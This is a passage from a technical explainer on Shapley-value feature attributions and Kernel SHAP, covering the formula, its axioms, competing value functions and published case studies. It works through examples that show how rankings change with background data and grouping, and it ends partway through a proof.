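# Kernel SHAP and Shapley-value explanations: how they work and how rankings change with the number of features or groups

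## What does a Shapley explanation say about one prediction?

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. Each input gets a number, which is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. The rule for dividing the prediction comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. Kernel SHAP is a popular procedure for estimating the numbers. It runs the model on chosen inputs and doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

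Merrick and Taly (2019) give a typical example in *The Explanation Game*. They trained a model on data from the lender Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default. The model scored one high-income applicant at 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 over the data. The Shapley explanation attributes 0.10 of that gap to the number of recently opened accounts and 0.03 to the applicant's address (rounding accounts for the rest). Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get 0.00. Most people who see these values will rank recent accounts first and address second, and conclude that nothing else mattered.

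The ranking of inputs can change even when the model does not. A different rule for filling in missing inputs, a different grouping of the inputs, or sampling error can each reorder it. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the exact Shapley values, without estimation error, and calculating them is mostly arithmetic.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to judge in advance what a game is worth to each player. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions of a classifier. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods shared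 one mathematical form. They proposed SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") values as the common measure that such methods approximate, and introduced Kernel SHAP to estimate them.

### Turning a prediction into a game

A model is a function $f$ that takes a row of numbers, the features, and returns a single number, the prediction. For a classifier, the prediction is the score of one class. The baseline is a reference row that represents knowing nothing about the case, and the explanation accounts for the difference between the model's outputs on the actual row and on the baseline.

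A player is whatever receives one share of the prediction, and for now each feature is one player. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the players whose actual values are kept while the others are treated as missing. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only that coalition is known. Most models cannot run on a row with missing values, so every value function includes a rule for filling them in, and different rules give different explanations. The simplest rule copies the missing values from the baseline.

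Take a model with three features,

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 12\,x_1x_2x_3 + 3\,x_3,$$

and a row in which all three equal 1. The prediction is 15. With a baseline of zeros, the reference output is 0, so there are 15 units to divide. Three players form eight coalitions:

| Coalition | Row that the model receives | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
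| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | (1, 1, 1) | 15 |

The Shapley value depends only on these eight numbers, so two models with different formulas but the same eight coalition values would get the same explanation.

### The formula

Write $N$ for the set of all players and $d$ for how many there are. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

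$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, which is the change in the output when $i$ becomes known after the members of $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the $d$ players are put in a random order, with every order equally likely (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $d!$ orders in all. The sum is therefore an average over orders. If we start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order, the Shapley value is the mean change in the output when feature $i$ switches.

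Every coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/d$, and the coalitions of that size share it equally. With three players, the empty coalition gets 1/3, each of the two coalitions of size one gets 1/6, and the coalition of the other two players gets 1/3.

For $x_1$ this leaves almost nothing to compute. It adds 0 to the empty coalition, 0 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_3$, and only when both others are known does it add anything: $15 - 3 = 12$. One third of 12 is 4. The same goes for $x_2$. For $x_3$ the contributions are 3, 3, 3 and 15, so

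$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 15 = 7.$$

The explanation of this prediction is therefore 4, 4 and 7, and the three shares sum to 15.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same values in a different way, which provides a good check. They split $v$ into what game theorists call dividends. A set's dividend is the part that its features produce jointly and that none of its smaller subsets produces. Each dividend is shared equally among the features in its set. Here only two dividends are nonzero, 3 for $x_3$ alone and 12 for the three features together. Each feature gets 4 of the 12, and $x_3$ also gets the 3.

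### Why this average and not another

Marginal contributions can be averaged in other ways. The Banzhaf value, for instance, gives every coalition the same weight. In the example it would assign 3, 3 and 6, which sum to 12, leaving 3 of the 15 units unassigned. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once.

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. An explanation has to account for the entire gap between prediction and baseline output, with no remainder. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that this also makes contributions easier to compare between rows and between models.
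- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values. In the example this is why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both get 4.
- Null player (or dummy): a player that never changes $v$, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a model that averages the outputs of several smaller models, the explanation is the average of their explanations, provided the rule for missing features is the same throughout.

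In the example, the axioms alone determine the answer. Linearity lets us treat the two terms of $f$ separately. In the term $3x_3$, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are null players and get zero, so by efficiency $x_3$ gets 3. In the term $12x_1x_2x_3$, all three features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 4. The general proof of uniqueness, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, works the same way, because every value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 when all members of a particular set of players are present and 0 otherwise.

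Lundberg and Lee derive the formula from slightly different premises. One premise, consistency, is that a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition.

These axioms are all conditions on $v$, which the analyst partly constructs. A feature that the model ignores is a null player only if the rule for missing features also gives it no effect, and some rules do not. Merrick and Taly conclude that the axioms alone do not make an explanation relevant. That seems right, because the axioms determine only how to divide the value of a game that someone has already chosen.

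### Each extra player doubles the work

Once the value function $v$ and the players are chosen, calculating exact Shapley values requires $v$ for every coalition. Adding one player doubles the number of coalitions, because each existing coalition can either include the new player or not. Three players make 8 coalitions, ten make 1,024, twenty make 1,048,576, and thirty make just over a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. A single $v(S)$ may also take many runs of the model, if the missing values come from a sample of rows (the background data) and $v(S)$ is the average output over them. With 20 players and 100 background rows, one explanation would take about 105 million runs.

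Masking one feature at a time needs only $d + 1$ evaluations, but it can make redundant features appear irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so neither value appears to matter. The full Shapley calculation detects the redundancy because it also includes the case where both values are hidden. If an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result with nothing known is 3/4, and it rises to 1 once either value is known. The two values split the difference of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8.

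The players counted by $d$ need not be individual features. Lundberg and Lee define their explanations over "simplified inputs" that map back to the original ones. For an image, a simplified input can be a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that is present or missing as a whole. An analyst with thirty columns of data could similarly sort them into five groups, which reduces the number of coalitions from about a billion to 32. Each group would receive a single share, which need not equal the sum of the shares its members would have received separately. The analyst chooses the number of players, sometimes for reasons of meaning and sometimes to save computing time.

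### One row or the whole dataset

Ordering the players by the absolute size of their Shapley values for a single row gives a local ranking. In the example, $x_3$ ranks first and the other two tie for second. Published charts of "feature importance" often show a global ranking instead, which usually orders the features by their mean absolute Shapley value over many rows. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling.

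The two rankings can disagree. Keep the same model and baseline and suppose that the dataset has three rows:

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The feature $x_3$ ranks first in the first row but last overall, because in the second and third rows its own effect of +3 offsets most of its share of a negative joint effect. Both rankings are correct. Someone whose application produced the first row should care about the first line of the table, while someone auditing the model will probably care more about the last.

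Global Shapley scores can also divide a model's predictive performance among its features, instead of its predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, a method that does this over a whole dataset, so a feature scores well only if it improves the model's predictions. They also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the four axioms do not by themselves make Shapley scores a sound basis for choosing which features to keep.

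### What the values do not claim

A feature's Shapley value is not the amount by which the output would change if that feature alone were altered. In the example, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 4, but setting it to 0 while leaving the others at 1 lowers the prediction by 12. The same holds for $x_2$, and setting $x_3$ to 0 lowers the prediction by the full 15. These three drops sum to 39, far more than the 15 to be explained, because each includes the whole joint term. Adding up the Shapley values of some features also does not reliably give the model's output when only those features are known. Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small additive model, here $4z_1 + 4z_2 + 7z_3$, where each $z$ is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is missing. This additive model is exact when all features are known and when none are, but it can be badly off when only some are known. For $x_1$ and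 $x_2$ without $x_3$, it gives 8, while the true coalition value is 0.

The values are also meaningful only relative to a reference, as Merrick and Taly stress. When they compared their loan applicant, who scored 0.28, with accepted applications instead of all applications, the average reference score fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The values for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The applicant and the model were the same, but the values now explained why the applicant's score differed from the average for accepted applications rather than the average for all applications.

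Reading SHAP values as causal effects is the misreading most likely to do damage. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's documentation, describes a model trained to predict which of 10,000 simulated subscribers would renew. Because the data were simulated, the true effect of every feature was known. In the SHAP values, reporting more bugs was associated with a higher predicted chance of renewal. This described the model correctly, because people who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report them, and renew anyway. But in the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one had a negative effect. Discounts had a slightly positive true effect but looked harmful, because the simulated sales force gave the largest discounts to the customers least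 interested in the product. Advertising had no effect but still ranked among the top three features, because the model used it as a proxy for usage and recent upgrades. The model did recover the true effect of the regional economy, which the simulation drew independently of all the other features. Real datasets seldom contain many features like that, and outside a simulation there is no list of true effects to check against.

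## What takes the place of a feature that is left out?

Most models cannot run with features missing, and copying the missing values from a baseline is only one way to handle this. Two analysts who define $v(S)$ differently will generally get different exact Shapley values for the same model and row, even if both evaluate every coalition.

### Four definitions of v(S)

Write $x$ for the row to explain, $x_S$ for its values on the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ for the missing features. The rule used so far, with one reference row $x'$, is the single-baseline value function:

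$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The choice of reference row can change how credit is split between features. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features and explain a row in which both equal 1. With a reference row of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a reference row of (1, 0), the first feature already has its actual value, so it gets 0 and the second gets the full 1.

The marginal value function uses the background data, a sample of $K$ rows, instead of one reference row. The analyst holds $x_S$ fixed, fills in the missing values from each background row in turn, and averages the outputs:

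$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The values that replace the left-out features all come from the same row of data, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the known values. For example, a borrower's high income can be combined with someone else's very small credit limit.

The conditional value function avoids such mismatches by averaging only over cases that agree with what is known:

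$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If the coalition contains a high income, the credit limit is now drawn from its distribution among people with high incomes. When all features are independent, the marginal and conditional functions are the same.

The retrained value function involves no filling in. The analyst trains a new model $f_S$ on the features in $S$ alone, in the same way as the original, and takes its prediction:

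$$v(S) = f_S(x_S).$$

This requires a separate model for each coalition, which is practical only when there are few features and the model is quick to train. The resulting Shapley values describe all of these models together, not just the one in use. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, describes a similar procedure that instead estimates the conditional value function of the original model. It fits a regression that uses the features in $S$ to predict the original model's outputs rather than the outcomes in the training data. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

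### Two correlated features

A small example, adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far the definitions can diverge. There are three features, each equal to 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The first two always have the same value, and the third is independent of them. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 10\,x_1 + 6\,x_3,$$

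so it never uses $x_2$. For a row in which all three features equal 1, the coalition values are:

| Coalition | Single baseline of zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| $x_1$ | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| $x_3$ | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 16 | 16 | 16 |

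The marginal and conditional columns differ in only two places, where $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. Under the conditional function, $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises by 5. Under the marginal function, $x_1$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nothing changes. Those two coalitions are enough to alter the ranking:

| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
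|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline of zeros | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Marginal | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |

With exact Shapley values, $x_1$ ranks first under the marginal function, but $x_3$ ranks first under the conditional function, where $x_1$'s 5 units are split between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The top-ranked feature can change even when the correlation is imperfect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in a proportion $q$ of cases, the conditional value of $x_1$ is $7.5 - 5q$ and that of $x_2$ is $5q - 2.5$. At 80 percent agreement, $x_1$ still leads with 3.5, followed by $x_3$ with 3 and $x_2$ with 1.5. At 90 percent, $x_1$ and $x_3$ tie, and above that $x_3$ leads.

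The retrained values depend on how the analyst trains the models. If the outcome in the training data always equals $10x_1 + 6x_3$ and every new model learns as much as its features allow, a model trained on $x_2$ alone will predict 13 for this row, and the retrained values will match the conditional ones. They would differ if the outcomes were noisy or the learner were less capable.

### Background data are part of the question

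Marginal Shapley values are averages of single-baseline Shapley values. Each background row serves once as the baseline, and by linearity the average over those explanations is the explanation for the averaged value function. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$, the marginal value of feature $j$ comes down to

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean in the background data. A feature gets a large share if its coefficient is large and its value is unusual for the background.

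So changing the background can change the ranking without any error in the calculation. If the background in the example contains only rows with $x_1 = 1$, the marginal values become 0, 0 and 3. $x_1$ drops from first place to a tie for last because all of the comparison cases now share its value. The values for Merrick and Taly's loan applicant likewise changed when the comparison group shrank to accepted applications.

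Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which this looks like a defect. A model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, where the first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the row (2, 2), the shares are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ unless $p = q$, although the model treats the features alike and both have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi think this violates symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the value further from its mean does more to move the output away from the average. Their view seems better if the purpose is to explain a difference from an average, and it means that readers can't interpret a ranking without knowing which average the analyst used.

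A background of 100 chosen rows defines a game with its own exact Shapley values. If those rows are a sample from a larger population, the values are also estimates of the population's values, and another sample of 100 rows may produce a different ranking.

### What Kernel SHAP uses by default

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. Kernel SHAP, as they proposed it, estimates the marginal one.

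Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, divide Kernel SHAP into a rule for estimating coalition values and a regression that turns those values into Shapley values. The rule should draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, but that distribution is seldom available. Kernel SHAP instead assumes that the features are independent and draws the missing ones from the background rows, regardless of the known values. The regression works equally well with coalition values estimated either way, so an analyst can replace the rule without changing the regression.

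According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all other Shapley software also computes only marginal values. One exception is a variant of Tree SHAP, a method for models made of decision trees. This variant is meant to estimate conditional values, but its estimates are often severely biased. Readers can reasonably assume that the values in a published SHAP analysis are marginal unless they are described as conditional, even if the article includes the conditional formula.

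### Unused features against unrealistic inputs

Aas and colleagues consider the independence assumption an error to correct. Janzing and colleagues think Lundberg and Lee arrived at the right function by accident, and wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP as Aas and colleagues had done.

Their main argument is that the conditional function gives credit to $x_2$ in the example, even though the model never reads that feature. Even if a lender showed that its model has no access to an applicant's nationality, a conditional explanation could still attribute part of the score to nationality because it correlates with something the model uses. The null-player axiom does not rule this out, because $x_2$ changes $v$ under the conditional function. But as Janzing and colleagues point out, people who rely on the axiom usually want it to hold for the model.

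They support the marginal function with an argument from causal inference. Observing that a feature has a certain value also reveals something about the features correlated with it, while setting the feature to that value leaves the others as they were. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which writes $do(\cdot)$ for setting a variable,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

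and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true income from the number that someone types into the model, and only the second is subject to the intervention. This also means that marginal values say nothing about what would happen if the person's income really changed.

Jullum, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, and colleagues object that the marginal function runs the model on implausible combinations of features that never appeared in training, where the output has little practical relevance. Suppose the model in the example also adds 100 whenever $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. That combination never occurs, so every prediction on real data stays the same. Yet the marginal values for the row of ones change from 5, 0 and 3 to 30, −25 and 3, while the conditional values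 are still 2.5, 2.5 and 3. A flexible model can easily behave oddly in regions where it had no data, and nobody would notice from its accuracy.

Defenders of the conditional function also have a reason to give credit to features the model doesn't use. Jullum and colleagues read a Shapley value roughly as the change in the prediction that comes from knowing the feature's value. On that reading, $x_2$ should get a share of the credit because knowing it helps predict the model's output. The lender's regulator might want this information, because it would show that nationality predicts the score even though the model never receives it.

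Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, make the more practical objection that the marginal function treats the sizes of brain regions as if they varied independently, which they do not in real brains. This only partly answers Janzing and colleagues, because their intervention changes the model's input and not the brain. But it is a good reason not to read marginal values as findings about brains.

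Kropiunig and Sørensen recommend marginal values for analysing how a model behaves and conditional values for studying data with complex dependence. They cite Chen and colleagues, who describe the choice as being "true to the model or true to the data". This is probably the right way to settle most cases, but both options still have weaknesses. Someone debugging a model with marginal values has to check whether the result depends on impossible inputs. Conditional values require a second model to estimate how the features depend on each other, and its errors end up in the explanation.

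### Each side's experiments

Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating the conditional function. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, so that the missing features have a conditional mean and covariance given by a standard formula. A second, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own observed distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. A third, which they call empirical, makes no such assumption and weights the training rows by how closely they match the known values:

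$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x, x^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D_S$ is a distance computed on the features in $S$, scaled by their variances and correlations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. As $\sigma$ grows, the rows' weights become equal and the method approaches ordinary Kernel SHAP. When $\sigma$ is small, only a few close rows count and the estimate is noisy. The empirical method worked well with up to about three known features and worse with more, so the team also combined it with the normal or copula method, using the latter for larger coalitions.

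They simulated data with 3 and with 10 features, which is few enough to evaluate every coalition. The models were linear regressions and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP was accurate under independence, but every alternative beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The hardest case had ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted-tree model. The mean absolute errors there were:

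| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Original Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical combined with normal | 0.199 |

The "true" values in these experiments are conditional Shapley values. The table therefore shows that Kernel SHAP estimates the conditional function poorly and how much estimates of that function vary between methods, but it cannot show that the conditional function is the right target.

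Janzing and colleagues got the opposite result in their experiments. They took linear models, for which they regard $\beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the obviously correct attribution, and measured how far marginal and conditional values fell from it. The marginal values came closer in 1,000 simulated runs with 3 features, and again with 10. They also came closer on smartphone motion data, where the team repeatedly drew four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. But the marginal function gives that same formula for any linear model, so only estimation error could have kept its values from matching. Each team scored the two functions against the answer that its own preferred function gives, so the experiments measure the distance between the functions well but don't settle which one is correct.

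### Twelve groups of bank features

Aas and colleagues also compared the two functions on real data and found differences for individual customers. They trained a boosted-tree model on 12,696 cases to predict mortgage default from 28 features, which summarised a year of daily balances and transactions. Kernel SHAP and the combined method gave similar values for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different values for two with many strong correlations, the standard deviation of the number of transactions and the maximum checking balance.

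To make the explanations easier to read, the team sorted the 28 features into twelve groups by their rank correlations and added up the Shapley values within each group. Kernel SHAP and the combined method ranked the groups very differently for both of the customers shown as examples. For the second customer, group 12 raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

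A bank that had to give this customer a reason would give opposite reasons depending on which value function it used. Both methods calculated values for the same 28 features and summed them over the same groups, so the set of players does not explain the difference. Sampling error may have contributed a little, since 28 features form about 268 million coalitions and both methods presumably used only a sample of them. Aas and colleagues consider their own ranking more trustworthy because of the simulations, but the true values are unknown here, and two customers are too few to estimate well how often such reversals happen.

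### A diagnostic test with eight features

*Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values* (Roder, Maguire and colleagues, 2021) compared Kernel SHAP with retrained Shapley values on VeriStrat, a commercial blood test that classifies lung-cancer patients' expected outcomes as "Good" or "Poor". The test measures eight features by mass spectrometry and finds the seven most similar samples in a reference set of 26, with 13 from each class. It then gives the patient the class that most of those seven samples belong to.

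This kind of classifier needs hardly any training, so the team could rerun it on all 256 subsets of the eight features for each of 256 patients. They scored Good as 1, Poor as −1 and the empty subset as 0. All eight features received equal shares for 39 percent of the Good patients (1/8 each) and 19 percent of the Poor ones (−1/8 each). The features were redundant in these patients, since every non-empty subset, even a single feature, gave the same class as all eight together. The first feature in a random order therefore receives the whole score of 1 or −1, and each feature comes first one time in eight.

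Kernel SHAP gave almost all of the credit to two features, at masses of 11,529 and 11,685, and did not reproduce the equal shares. The mean squared difference between its values and the retrained ones was 0.0455, or a typical difference of about 0.21 per feature, which is larger than the 1/8 in dispute. Estimates of the conditional function came closer, with mean squared differences of 0.0263 for the normal distribution and 0.0243 for the copula, although the team had only the 26 reference samples to estimate how the features depend on each other.

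Roder and colleagues call the retrained values exact and treat the others as approximations to them. The retrained values are exact, but for a different value function from the one Kernel SHAP uses. For Kernel SHAP, the team held the known features fixed, filled in the rest from each of the 26 reference samples, averaged the classifications of the full eight-feature test, and entered these averages into the Shapley formula. With only eight features, they did not need to sample coalitions, so the gap between the retrained and Kernel SHAP values comes mostly, and perhaps entirely, from the different value functions.

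The same point undermines their claim that Kernel SHAP breaks the symmetry axiom. For some patients, the two dominant features were interchangeable in every retrained subset but received unequal Kernel SHAP values. Symmetry requires equal values only if the features are interchangeable under the value function that Kernel SHAP used, and the retrained results cannot show whether they were.

Both results may well be correct. Roder and colleagues suggest that the two features dominate partly because their values are the largest and so have the most influence on which reference samples count as similar. If so, the eight-feature test depends mainly on those two, but a version without them would still classify many patients the same way. Their warning about unrealistic inputs applies here too, since some pairs of features had correlations as high as 0.996 and the filled-in rows don't preserve those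 correlations.

### A comparison on brain scans

Kropiunig and Sørensen compared marginal and conditional values on a much larger dataset, 39,625 participants in the UK Biobank health study. One boosted-tree model predicted age from 179 measurements of brain structure and explained 58 percent of the variance in new data. Another predicted fluid intelligence (reasoning ability) and explained 6 percent. They used the same 1,000 background rows for both methods, explained 250 predictions at a time, and ranked the inputs by mean absolute Shapley value.

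For age, 8 of the top 15 features under Kernel SHAP were mean signal intensities, mostly of structures deep in the brain such as the thalamus. The volumes of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, also ranked high. The conditional ranking put the ventricles first, followed by the thalamus, the nucleus accumbens and the pallidum. The two rankings are broadly compatible, but Kernel SHAP ranked 179 single measurements, while the conditional method ranked 16 anatomical groups. Kropiunig and Sørensen grouped the measurements and calculated one value per group because the conditional method could not handle 179 players.

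They also trained four models on separate quarters of the data and checked how well the rankings agreed, using a weighted version of Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Model | Kernel SHAP, 179 features | Conditional, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

These figures do not show that conditional values are more stable, because the value function and the players changed together and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Kropiunig and Sørensen note that shorter lists naturally agree more. Grouping also combines correlated measurements that different models can substitute for one another. Running Kernel SHAP on the same 16 groups would have separated the two effects and required at most 65,536 coalitions per prediction.

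## How does Kernel SHAP get Shapley values from a regression?

Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values with a regression rather than by averaging marginal contributions. It calculates the model's output for many coalitions, fits a weighted linear regression to those outputs, and reports the coefficients. If the regression includes every coalition and uses the right weights, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values for any value function.

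### Fitting one number per player

The regression approximates the value function by an additive model,

$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,$$

with a starting value $\phi_0$ and one coefficient per player. Each coalition is one observation. Its explanatory variables are $d$ zeros and ones that record which players are present, and its outcome is $v(S)$. The earlier example, $f = 12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$ with a row of ones and a baseline of zeros, gives eight observations and four unknowns.

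No additive model can fit those eight values, because 12 of the 15 units appear only when all three features are known. The regression must therefore leave errors, and the coalition weights determine where. Covert and Lee (2021) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that different weights produce different well-known ways of dividing credit. Equal weights on all eight coalitions produce the Banzhaf values 3, 3 and 6, with a $\phi_0$ of −3. The fitted output is then −3 for the baseline and 9 for the actual row, although the model returns 0 and 15.

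Kernel SHAP minimises a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The function $w$ is the Shapley kernel. It depends only on the coalition's size $s$, and $\binom{d}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must have no error there. In practice this means two constraints:

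$$\phi_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_{i \in N}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

The second constraint is the efficiency axiom, so every solution of the regression satisfies it. The sum then runs over the other $2^d - 2$ coalitions.

Software can enforce the constraints by solving for one coefficient in terms of the others. Aas and colleagues mention a shortcut, which is to give the two special coalitions a large finite weight $C$, such as one million. In the example, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then $36C/(9C+1)$, and that of $x_3$ is larger by 3. If $C$ is 1/3, the kernel weight of the other six coalitions, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values again. If $C$ is one million, they differ from 4, 4 and 7 by less than a millionth.

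### The example by hand

With three players, a coalition of one has weight $2/(3\cdot1\cdot2) = 1/3$ and a coalition of two has weight $2/(3\cdot2\cdot1) = 1/3$. All six weights are equal, so they don't affect where the minimum lies. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three coefficients. The task is to minimise

$$a^2 + b^2 + (c-3)^2 + (a+b)^2 + (a+c-3)^2 + (b+c-3)^2$$

subject to $a + b + c = 15$. The constraint lets us replace $a + b$ by $15 - c$, and likewise for the other pairs, which separates the three unknowns:

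$$\bigl[a^2 + (12-a)^2\bigr] + \bigl[b^2 + (12-b)^2\bigr] + \bigl[(c-3)^2 + (15-c)^2\bigr].$$

Each bracket is smallest when its coefficient is halfway between what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. For $x_1$ these are 0 and 12, so the midpoint is 6. The midpoints for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 6 and 9. The three midpoints add up to 21, which is 6 too many. The brackets all rise equally fast on either side of their midpoints, so taking 2 from each coefficient corrects the total while increasing the brackets the least. This gives 4, 4 and 7, the same values as the Shapley formula.

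The fit itself is poor:

| Coalition | $v(S)$ | Fitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 3 | 11 | 8 |

The squared errors sum to 240. An even split of 5, 5 and 5 would give 252, and any other division of the 15 units also gives more than 240. A large remaining error shows that the features act jointly, which one number per player cannot represent. It is not a sign that the Shapley values are wrong. To represent these joint effects, *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) extends the regression to interactions between players.

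### Why the coefficients equal the Shapley values

A proof for any number of players can compare two players at a time. First, the kernel has a simpler form. Writing out the factorials gives

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{d\,\binom{d-2}{s-1}},$$

which, apart from the constant factor $1/d$, is the version that Fumagalli and colleagues use. For any two players $i$ and $j$, the number $\binom{d-2}{s-1}$ counts the coalitions of size $s$ that contain $i$ but not $j$. Those coalitions therefore have a combined weight of $1/d$, whatever their size. There are $d-1$ possible sizes from 1 to $d-1$, so over all sizes the combined weight is $(d-1)/d$.

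Suppose the coefficients are at the minimum and we move a tiny amount of credit from $j$ to $i$. The total stays the same, so the constraints still hold. The move raises the fitted value of coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$, lowers it for coalitions that contain $j$ but not $i$, and leaves the rest unchanged. At the minimum, a tiny move in either direction can't improve the fit, so the weighted errors of the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$ must add up to the same total as those of the coalitions that contain $j$ but not $i$.

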